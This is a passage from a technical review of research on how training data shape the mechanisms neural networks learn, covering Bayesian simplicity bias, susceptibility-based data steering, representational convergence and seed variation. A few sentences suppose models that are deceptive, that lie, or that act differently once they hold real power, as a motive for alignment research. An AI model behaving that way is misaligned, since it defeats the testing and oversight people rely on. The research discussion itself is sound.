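where Δ*L* is B's loss minus A's, and Δλ is B's coefficient minus A's. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can multiply the odds by a moderate factor.

Suppose A is simpler, with Δλ = 2. If the losses are equal, the odds in favour of A are *n*², or 10<sup>12</sup> to 1 for a million examples. Now suppose A's loss is higher by 0.0001 per example. Over a million examples this adds up to 100, which outweighs the simplicity term of 2 × 13.8 = 27.6, so B is strongly favoured.

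| Examples | Equal loss | A's loss higher by 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10<sup>8</sup> to 1 for A | 4 × 10<sup>7</sup> to 1 for A |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>10</sup> to 1 for A | 450,000 to 1 for A |
| 1,000,000 | 10<sup>12</sup> to 1 for A | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> to 1 for B |

Above about 250,000 examples, the difference in loss outweighs the difference in simplicity. The loss term grows in proportion to *n*, while the simplicity term grows only with the logarithm of *n*. With ten trillion tokens, a loss gap of about three billionths per token would outweigh even Δλ = 1,000. The formula therefore supports contingency only where solutions have almost exactly the same loss on the training data. The two bracket rules were designed to meet this condition. Two mechanisms in a language model may also meet it, if they perform equally well on every text that people have written and differ only in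 situations that have never come up. But if their losses on the training text differ at all, a large enough dataset will favor the one with the lower loss.

### Why some researchers want this theory for alignment

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to make an argument about AI alignment, which they define as ensuring that a system is trying to do what a human wants. They observe that most current methods, from fine-tuning on good examples to reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing the data a model trains on. The data shape the loss, the loss directs the optimiser, the optimiser builds structure inside the network, and this structure determines what the model does in new situations. Developers choose the data and test some of the resulting behaviour. Since two networks can pass the same tests but work differently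 inside, they conclude that testing can't give enough assurance about a widely deployed, generally intelligent system, and that researchers need to understand the steps between the data and the behaviour.

The odds formula also implies that a flawless specification could still produce the wrong model. Let B be the behaviour that developers intend, including its exceptions and fine distinctions, and let A be a shortcut that satisfies nearly all of the specification. Even if B has the lowest loss, the posterior gives A more probability until *n* is large enough. An experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers has been cited as evidence that gradient descent can behave like this. The networks first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one with lower loss, much as the posterior does when *n* grows. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalised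 and the complex one had memorised its training tasks, so a bias towards simplicity can help as well as harm.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked so far. They reply that people built steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to extreme pressures. This supports having some theory, though not necessarily a theory of internal structure. A developer could instead learn from many small training runs how data affect behaviour, without looking inside the networks. That would be enough if the developer could test the behaviour that matters beforehand. The case for studying structure is strongest where such a test is impossible, for example when a model might act differently once it has real power. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that the understanding needed for safety may turn out to be intractable.

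They divide the work ahead into "learning to read" (interpretability) and "learning to write" (choosing data to produce a desired structure). Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* attempts the second.

### From a change in the data to a change in structure

In physics, *susceptibility* is how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an outside field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to neural networks in *Structural Inference*. Their "field" is a small change in the data, such as replacing a share *h* of ordinary text with legal text. The response is the change in an *observable*, φ, a number computed from the weights that reflects some part of the network's structure. For an attention head, φ is the rise in loss when that head's weights vary and all the others stay fixed.

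Let μ be the average of φ over the posterior. It depends on *h* because the loss does:

μ(*h*) = ∫φ(*w*)e<sup>−*nL*<sub>*h*</sub>(*w*)</sup>d*w* / ∫e<sup>−*nL*<sub>*h*</sub>(*w*)</sup>d*w*

(The starting distribution of the weights belongs in both integrals, but it doesn't affect the next step.) Let *D*(*w*) be the loss on legal text minus the loss on ordinary text. Raising *h* slightly changes the loss by *D* per unit of *h*. Differentiating the fraction then gives −*n* times the average of φ*D* minus the product of the separate averages. That difference is a covariance, so, after dividing by *n*, the susceptibility is

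χ = −Cov(φ, *D*)

This result is useful because χ can be found without retraining the network. Baker and colleagues added small random disturbances to a trained network's weights while pulling the weights back towards their trained values, and recorded how φ and *D* varied together. In a three-million-parameter language model, patterns in these measurements distinguished the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads.

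With several observables and several kinds of data, each observable has one susceptibility for each kind. For small changes the effects add up, so dμ<sub>*i*</sub> is the sum of χ<sub>*ik*</sub>d*h*<sub>*k*</sub> over all the kinds of data *k*. In matrix form this is the equation dμ = χ d*h*. (Wang and Murfet absorb the factor of *n* into the units.) To steer a network, they run the equation backwards:

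d*h* = χ<sup>†</sup>dμ

Here dμ is the change the trainer wants, d*h* is the reweighting that should produce it, and χ<sup>†</sup> is the *pseudoinverse* of χ. The pseudoinverse equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. Otherwise it gives the smallest reweighting that comes as close to the target as possible.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose a trainer wants bracket classifiers to check nesting. The two observables are the complexities λ of the nesting solution and the counting solution, and the trainer can change the weight of two kinds of training string, P and Q. Let the measured susceptibilities (invented for this example) be

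| | More weight on P | More weight on Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Complexity of nesting** | 4 | 1 |
| **Complexity of counting** | 1 | 2 |

The trainer wants to lower the first complexity by 0.07 and raise the second by 0.07, which means solving

4*x* + *y* = −0.07  and  *x* + 2*y* = 0.07

The first equation gives *y* = −0.07 − 4*x*. Putting this into the second gives −7*x* − 0.14 = 0.07, so *x* = −0.03 and *y* = 0.05. The trainer should give P strings 3% less weight and Q strings 5% more.

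The reweighting moves the gap in complexity by 0.14 in favour of nesting. With a million examples, that multiplies the odds of nesting by e<sup>0.14 × 13.8</sup>, or about 7. Both rules classify every training string correctly, so the reweighting cannot create a difference in loss between them, and the whole shift comes from complexity. A small, deliberate change could therefore decide between mechanisms that fit the data equally well.

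In practice, Wang and Murfet used a shortcut and looked for the strings whose two susceptibilities differed most. Reweighting in proportion to this difference is exactly right only if the squared entries in each row of the table have the same total. Here the totals are 17 and 5, and the differences are −3 for P and +1 for Q. Changing the weights in that ratio would lower both complexities, nesting's by eleven times as much as counting's. The odds would still move the right way, but counting would become slightly simpler instead of more complex.

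### Targets that no reweighting can reach

Now suppose both rows of the table contain 2 and 1. Any reweighting then changes the two complexities by the same amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The target of −0.07 and +0.07 lies outside the *range* of χ, the set of changes that some d*h* can produce, and the pseudoinverse returns a reweighting of zero. More computing power or a better choice of weights would not help, at least to first order. New kinds of data might, since each adds a column to the table.

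In practice, the two rows are more likely to be nearly proportional than exactly so. If the second row is 2 and 1.01, an exact solution exists, but it requires cutting the weight of P by about 700% and raising that of Q by 1,400%. A weight can't fall by more than 100%, and the equation only covers much smaller changes. The pseudoinverse divides by how strongly each pattern in the data affects the network, so where that effect is weak, it produces large changes and magnifies measurement errors. In Wang and Murfet's original language model, the pattern associated with the induction circuit accounted for 2.2% of the variance in the susceptibilities, compared with 96% for the strongest pattern. If the square roots of these figures reflect the strength of the effects, shifting the induction pattern by a given amount takes about 6.5 times as much reweighting as shifting the strongest one.

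Choosing the target is a separate difficulty. The equation needs a number that represents the wanted structure, and nobody yet has one for honesty. Wang and Murfet suggest constraints such as "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data", but only as ideas for future work.

### Whether gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling

All of this concerns the posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet call the link between the two a hypothesis and rely partly on *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the version that uses small random batches. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment until each fitted its training set perfectly, and counted how often each pattern of answers on the test set came up. They then estimated how often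 each pattern would come up under Bayesian sampling, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two frequencies agreed closely for several architectures and small image and text datasets, though the optimiser and batch size made smaller differences.

This is good evidence about ordinary test answers. But steering needs the correspondence to hold between mechanisms that agree on ordinary inputs, and Mingard and colleagues would have counted two such mechanisms as the same function. The bracket classifiers raise a doubt about whether it does. With their 200,000 training strings, the posterior would produce, say, seven counting networks for every three nesting networks only if the two values of λ differed by about 0.07. So when networks trained from different seeds learn different rules, either the rules' complexities are almost exactly equal or chance in the training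 process affects which rule a network learns in a way the formula leaves out.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the strong claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". They find it more plausible that the probability of ending in a basin (the whole region from which training flows to a given solution) depends on the basin's total size. This weaker claim would be enough for choosing between mechanisms in different basins. However, λ describes only the bottom of a basin, and a basin with a flat bottom need not be the largest.

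A more direct test compares gradient descent with picking at random among all the networks that fit the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how accurate a typical randomly picked network would be. For one small architecture trained on 30 images of handwritten digits, the randomly picked network classified 28.5% of new images correctly, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank in most of their comparisons as the data grew, which suggests that the Bayesian picture becomes more accurate with more data. But every weight in these networks was either +1 or −1, and language models train on far more data than 600 images. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves a related result for matrix factorisation, a simple relative of the linear network.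 When the network is wide compared with its depth, random picking fails to generalise and gradient descent is necessary.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) offer a compromise in *Almost Bayesian*. They argue that late in training, gradient descent settles into something like the posterior, restricted to the regions it can reach. It might not reach a region because features learned early remove gradients, or because a circuit needs many parts at once. If these obstacles matter a great deal, the order of learning determines which solutions are available, and λ at best determines which of them the network learns.

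Steering can work if examples that favour a mechanism under the posterior also favour it under gradient descent, even if the two don't match exactly, and reweighting in *Patterning* did shift both the induction circuit and the bracket rules. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested a similar prediction. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. From the susceptibilities, they predicted that the network would learn about such paths more easily from grids with fewer filled cells, and it did when they retrained it on more of those grids. They based the prediction only on cells that had to be filled for a path to exist. The susceptibility for all cells together mainly showed how well the network matched the range of densities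 in its data, so they had to know which part of the task to measure. The prediction was also about how fast the network would learn, which is easier to predict than which of two mechanisms it would learn.

### Whether small responses predict large ones

The equation dμ = χ d*h* describes very small changes, and practical interventions are larger. Wang and Murfet designed one set of bracket strings to make the counting solution more complex. The strings instead made both counting and nesting simpler, but simplified nesting more, which happened to serve the same purpose. Wang and Murfet had removed about two-thirds of the original negative examples to make room for the new strings, and they suggest that this change may have been too large for a linear prediction.

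Linear predictions are least reliable where a network is about to switch solutions. In the earlier example, a linear network has room for only one of two nearly equal modes. Weakening the stronger mode by 0.5% lowers the learned strength by 0.5%, as a susceptibility would predict, but weakening it by 2% makes a new network learn the other mode. Measurements around the first solution don't reveal the coming switch, because the small disturbances never reach the second solution.

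Wang and Murfet avoid this problem by measuring at both solutions, which they could do because Li and colleagues had already trained bracket classifiers of each kind. A trainer who wants to keep a language model from becoming deceptive would first need a comparable model that is deceptive, and a way to tell the two apart. The measurements for the induction experiment also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed for measuring.

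## Do separately trained networks represent the world alike?

If the statistics of the training data determine what a network learns, separately trained networks should represent the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers can test this by comparing two trained models, without understanding how either works, and since 2024 they have compared hundreds of pairs. They still disagree about whether the representations are similar, partly because different measures of similarity can give different results for the same pair.

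### Two measures of similarity

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same *n* inputs and compare how each network arranges them relative to one another. Comparing activations number by number makes no sense, because one network may use 768 numbers per input and another 4,096, in no particular order. To compare a language model with a vision model, researchers use captioned pictures, giving the caption to the language model and the picture to the vision model.

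*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* measures how much two networks agree on which inputs are similar. For each input, one lists the *k* inputs with the most similar activations in network A, then does the same for network B. The score is the fraction of the *k* inputs that appear in both lists, averaged over all inputs.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), uses every pair of inputs. One first subtracts each network's average activations, then makes a table *K* for each network. The entry for inputs *i* and *j* is the inner product of their activations, which is large when they point the same way. The score is

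CKA = Σ*K*<sub>A</sub>(*i*,*j*)*K*<sub>B</sub>(*i*,*j*) / √[Σ*K*<sub>A</sub>(*i*,*j*)² · Σ*K*<sub>B</sub>(*i*,*j*)²]

and it equals 1 when the two tables are proportional.

Suppose two networks represent each of six words by a single number:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | −11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| **Network B** | −11 | −9 | 9 | 11 | −1 | 1 |

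Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 1, but CKA is only 0.26. With one number per input, CKA is the squared correlation between the rows, here (206/406)². Both networks put cats near dogs, but one puts animals closer to vehicles and the other puts them closer to flowers. For *k* = 2 the overlap drops to 0.5, because no word has the same second-nearest neighbour in both networks.

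Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap when they proposed the Platonic hypothesis in 2024. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using *k* = 10. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

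### How much similarity arises by chance

A score of 0.16 means little until one knows what unrelated representations would score. Gröger and colleagues worked this out for both measures.

With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,001, each input has 1,000 possible neighbours when neighbour overlap is measured. If network B's list is unrelated to network A's, each of A's ten neighbours has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being on B's list. The lists then share 0.1 entries on average, so the average overlap is 0.1/10 = 0.01. In general, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), however wide the networks are. Huh and colleagues' overlap of 0.16 is therefore about sixteen times the chance level.

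The chance level of CKA rises with the width *d*, the number of activations per input. When *d* is large and there are few inputs, random activations for any two inputs are almost perpendicular. Both similarity tables then have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike even if the networks have nothing in common. For purely random activations, the chance level is close to *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,001 inputs, that is 0.09 for 100 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations vary along fewer directions, which lowers these figures, but wide networks can still score higher just because they are wide.

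Depth causes a second problem. Researchers don't know in advance which layers should match, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while a 32-layer and a 24-layer network have 768. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average with 144 pairs and 3.2 with 768. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. But larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their raw scores could rise with size even if their representations were no more alike.

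To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times so that they no longer match their pictures, and repeat the whole procedure after each shuffle, including the search for the best layer pair. This gives a threshold *c* that unrelated representations exceed only about 5% of the time. A score *s* below the threshold becomes 0, and a higher one becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

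They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no similarity after correction, so the models matched in which inputs are close but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, but networks could share all their neighbourhoods and still differ in overall layout, as in the example with six words.

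Bangachev and colleagues suggest why neighbourhoods would be easier to share. In their model, every network represents an object as a sum of its attributes but weights the attributes differently. A robin and a sparrow share so many attributes that they end up close under almost any weighting. The similarity between a robin and a lorry, which share few, depends mostly on each network's weights and on noise.

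### Whether the correction removes too much

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can make a global trend disappear. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level at every layer, but CKA's chance level is higher in layers whose activations vary along more directions. When the best score over all layers is corrected, the layer with the highest chance level determines the threshold, even if the best match is at a different layer.

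Suppose a small model has a best CKA score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the score now falls with model size instead of rising. Shi and colleagues found this kind of change in three of four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

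| Family | Before correction | After correcting the best layer pair |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. The trend measured with a variant of CKA whose chance level is zero at every layer also persisted. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

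Their explanation passed a fairly demanding test. They forecast the thresholds from the activations of single models, before comparing any pair. Combined with the raw scores, these forecasts predicted which of two corrected scores would be higher in 352 of 357 Pythia comparisons, and all 352 predictions were correct. But the trends are based on little data. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant result. The trends also depend on how the activations are prepared. With Huh and colleagues' preparation, which clips extreme values, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, but without the clipping they were −1.00 and −0.92. This also weakens the case for the Aristotelian hypothesis, since its main evidence is a trend in neighbour overlap.

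*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Neighbour overlap is a local measure and CKA a global one, but CKA also depends on *how strongly* inputs are related, while neighbour overlap depends only on *which* inputs are related. This second distinction might instead explain the difference that Gröger and colleagues attributed to scale.

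To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. They built each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the inputs, and measured the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. This share generally rose with model size, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. You and colleagues then weighted each shared link by how closely its length matched in the two networks, and varied how strictly they penalized mismatches. The table shows how much of the original score remained, with a hypothetical 10% mismatch for scale.

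| Strictness | Credit for a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Stricter | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Very strict | 0.007% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule can only lower the credit, so some fall is inevitable. Mismatches averaging a little under 20%, a fairly modest disagreement, would produce roughly these percentages. However, the credit's rise with model size also flattened as the rule became stricter, both locally and globally. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related at every scale, but much less on the distances between them.

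The global half of that conclusion is weak. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because no shorter link can connect that input to the tree. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links the trees shared were of this kind, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The other links matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size was established.

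### How close the neighbours are

When each input has ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs, its neighbours are the nearest 1%. In a collection this small, the closest match to a picture of a sports car may be some other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures and captions while keeping *k* = 10. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both models found better neighbours in the larger collection, but rarely the same ones. The vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model a caption about the same make of car.

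When *k* grew with the collection, so that the neighbours were always the nearest 1%, the overlap stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues infer that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in overlap comes at least partly from applying a finer test, which is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' inference. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a collection 64-fold, the overlap fell by about 90% for vision–language pairs and, going by the fitted slopes, by about 60% for pairs of vision models. It hardly changed for pairs of small language models that differed only in random seed.

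Language models agree with each other in much more detail than they agree with vision models. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long captions of pictures from the same category, such as one breed of dog, and ranked the distances between the captions. The rankings from different model families correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison is more relevant than the ones with pictures to the question of what a language model's training data can change. The agreement is also less surprising, because the developers of these models draw on much of the same internet text.

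It is unclear whether better models still agree more. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia pictures and found that overlap with vision models no longer rose with scores on reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between overlap and scores on a general-knowledge test was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 when those descriptions were cut to a tenth of their length, so quality seems to matter more than length. Scores on mathematical word problems had no significant correlation with overlap. The trend may therefore reflect knowledge of the visible world more than general capability.

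### Networks that have learned nothing

Two networks may also represent the world alike because of how they are built. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with random weights. The untrained networks were more alike, with an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for the trained networks, and an overlap for *k* = 5 of 0.592, against 0.435.

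With only 800 inputs, chance could account for part of the CKA figures, but not for the neighbour overlap, whose chance level is 5/799, or 0.6%. A network with random weights probably still gives similar activations to problems with similar wording or format, so any two such networks would share many of the same neighbours. Gröger and colleagues' correction would count this as genuine similarity, because shuffling the inputs destroys it. Comparisons between language models therefore also need a baseline from untrained networks. This is less of a concern for comparisons between pictures and captions, which have no wording in common.

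Usama and Chang conclude that networks start out similar and training makes them less so, and that the remaining similarity is only left over from before training. The averages support the first claim better than the second. Untrained networks might group problems by wording and trained ones by subject, in which case much of the trained networks' agreement would be new, even though there is less of it. Comparing the averages can't rule this out.

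To find where in the network the agreement occurs, they split each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it, so the models processed the question in similar ways and then diverged as they produced an answer. This may not hold for every kind of input, since Herbst and colleagues found that two text-generating models often agreed most in their later layers when given picture captions.

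Agreement was also higher on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true for mathematics. Models evidently don't need to know the answer to a problem to represent it similarly.

In another test, Usama and Chang trained a classifier on one model's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then applied it to a second model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the classifier used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. The shared signal was faint, so this is weak evidence about shared information in general, but it illustrates how a network can represent something without relying on it.

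### What a trainer can infer

Vision models and language models learn from very different data but still represent broad categories similarly. Some structure therefore survives large changes to the data, and filtering a few topics out of a text collection is unlikely to rearrange it. However, these studies compare finished models that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show how much a particular edit to the data would change a particular representation.

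The data also does not always determine the arrangement, which can depend on the training procedure. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear networks to reproduce their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size met their standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples. However, all 96 pairs of ordinary image classifiers trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours even without the penalty, which Shi and colleagues had not expected.

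A finding of agreement also applies only to the inputs that researchers compared. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. For example, if the inputs are all red squares and blue circles, a classifier that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape could get a perfect score on either measure, because both divide the inputs into the same two groups.

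Even if two networks represented every possible input in the same way, they could use those representations differently. For example, two language models could separate true statements from false ones in the same way, but one could use the distinction to tell the truth and the other to lie. A trainer might then be able to change whether a model is honest without being able to change how it represents truth. To find out how representations are used, researchers have to compare the networks' computations.

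## Do networks that differ only in random seed learn the same algorithm?

The cleanest way to compare what networks compute is to train the same architecture on the same dataset several times, changing only the seed. In very small networks, researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm. In language models, they have to rely on partial evidence, such as which tokens the attention heads attend to or which word the network predicts next.

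### Adding hours on a clock

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. Small networks that learn it usually place the numbers around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks then compute the sum in one of two ways.

The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour face each hour takes up 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is two o'clock. The network has only the sine and cosine of each angle, so it has to multiply them, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

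The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 5 and 9 lies at 210°, and doubling that gives 420° again. This avoids multiplying the two inputs together, but the midpoint moves towards the centre as the points get further apart. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

Networks get around this by using several circles with different spacings. Zhong and colleagues used the numbers 0 to 58. If these go once around the circle, the midpoint of two numbers 29 apart is only 2.7% of the way from the centre to the edge. On a second circle, where each step is twice as large, the same two numbers nearly coincide and their midpoint is 99.9% of the way out.

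Whether a network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm depended heavily on its architecture. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, while networks with attention fixed to weigh both numbers equally learned the pizza. The seed has a smaller effect, changing which circles a network uses.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that all of these are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact theorem, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2. Similarly, each circle in a network favours a group of answers, and several circles together single out the right one. Clock and pizza differ in how they compute each circle's contribution.

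Both descriptions can be correct. Two networks nearly always share an algorithm if it is described abstractly enough, for example as "addition", so a claim that they share one is only interesting if it rules something out. This claim does, because it predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. But the difference between multiplying and averaging still matters to someone who wants to find and edit the relevant circuit.

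Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm matters less for its behaviour. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible questions, so two networks that answer all of them correctly cannot disagree on any input, even if they use different algorithms.

### Two rules for one set of brackets

The bracket task of Li and colleagues uses two rules: a string must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the brackets must be in a proper order. The training set contained 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets, half labelled true and half false, and every string satisfied both rules or neither. A further 1,000 test strings satisfied only the first rule.

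| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | First bracket opens? | Where it could appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training, labelled true |
| `(()(()` | No | No | Yes | Training, labelled false |
| `())(()` | Yes | No | Yes | Test only |
| `)(()()` | Yes | No | No | Test only |

A network that counts accepts all the test strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them all. The share of strings a network rejects therefore shows which rule it learned.

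Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of *weight decay*, a pressure towards small weights. They trained each of the 18 combinations from five sets of starting weights, using three orders of the data for each set. All 270 networks labelled at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly.

The networks behaved differently on the test strings. Sixty-six accepted every string, as counting requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of the strings, though only three rejected all of them. Another 18 classified strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one, a rule nobody had planned for.

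Those 18 networks can't have used the first-bracket rule on ordinary strings, because the rule misclassifies half of the false strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a leftover circuit, which the network relied on early in training and later learned to suppress, but only on familiar inputs. Two observations support this. One-layer networks that ended up counting often passed through a stage with the same test score, and all 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts. If this explanation is right, a circuit with no visible effect on ordinary data can still determine what a network does on other inputs.

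Only 53% of the networks settled on counting or nesting by Li and colleagues' own criterion, and the first-bracket group accounts for only a small part of the rest. These results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that networks follow one rule or another, with little in between.

Depth and weight decay mattered most. Of the 66 perfect counters, 61 had one layer and none had two. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting, which is hard to reconcile with the view that one rule is simply simpler than the other. Architecture can even make all networks favour the same rule. Li and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time, and all of them rejected more than 60% of the test strings.

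With all these settings fixed, changing the seed for either the starting weights or the data order still often changed the test score by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. The two effects were about the same size.

Before trying to steer the outcome through the data, Wang and Murfet ran a larger test of the seed alone. They trained 100 networks with the same three-layer design on the original kind of training data, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders. The networks rejected 31% of the test strings on average, but few scored close to that average. Differences in seed alone produced two peaks in the scores, with most networks near counting and a smaller group near nesting.

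Li and colleagues examined 79 small language models that turn English statements into questions, and these also fell into two clusters. On the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main one. The two rules differ on "The dogs that do wait can sing", where the first gives "Do the dogs that wait can sing?" and the second gives "Can the dogs that do wait sing?"

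Among the two-layer and three-layer bracket networks, 96% of those with an attention head that tracked nesting rejected most of the test strings, so such a head was a reliable sign that a network had learned the nesting rule. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of the strings had no such head. They must have rejected them some other way, perhaps with attention spread almost evenly, which is known to be enough for the task.

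### Language models on the same schedule

For most of what a language model does, researchers have no pair of candidate rules to test, so they look for parts with a recognisable job and check whether those parts appear in every run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes several ways in which two circuits could match. They could do the same job, appear at the same time in training, sit at the same depth, connect to the same other parts, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

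Trott then tested timing and depth on Pythia, a public family of language models with several seeds per size and saved copies from throughout training. Using nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at almost the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes.

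Depth was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token head formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. So a researcher who had studied one run would know when to look for the head in another, but only roughly where. (Trott measured where the heads attend and did not test what the network uses them for.)

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied the more demanding ability to tell apart a word's meanings in different contexts, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The smallest Pythia model came close to its final performance by step 2,000, about 1.4% of the way through training, as certain attention heads began to attend to the informative word. They repeated the analysis of its development on all of that model's seeds.

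Shared timing across training runs is limited evidence that the networks learn the same algorithm, because it may have other causes. Runs in the same family use the same schedule for the size of the training steps, which start small and grow early on, and this may explain some of the shared timing. Some may also come from the order in which the statistics of text become learnable.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained a two-layer, three-million-parameter model from four seeds and measured the susceptibility of each of its 16 attention heads to many tokens in context. This gave each token 16 numbers, which they reduced to a position on a two-dimensional map. In all four runs, the same kinds of token, such as word endings, numerals and repeated phrases, tended to occupy the same parts of the map. The maps also developed in much the same way, with some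 differences.

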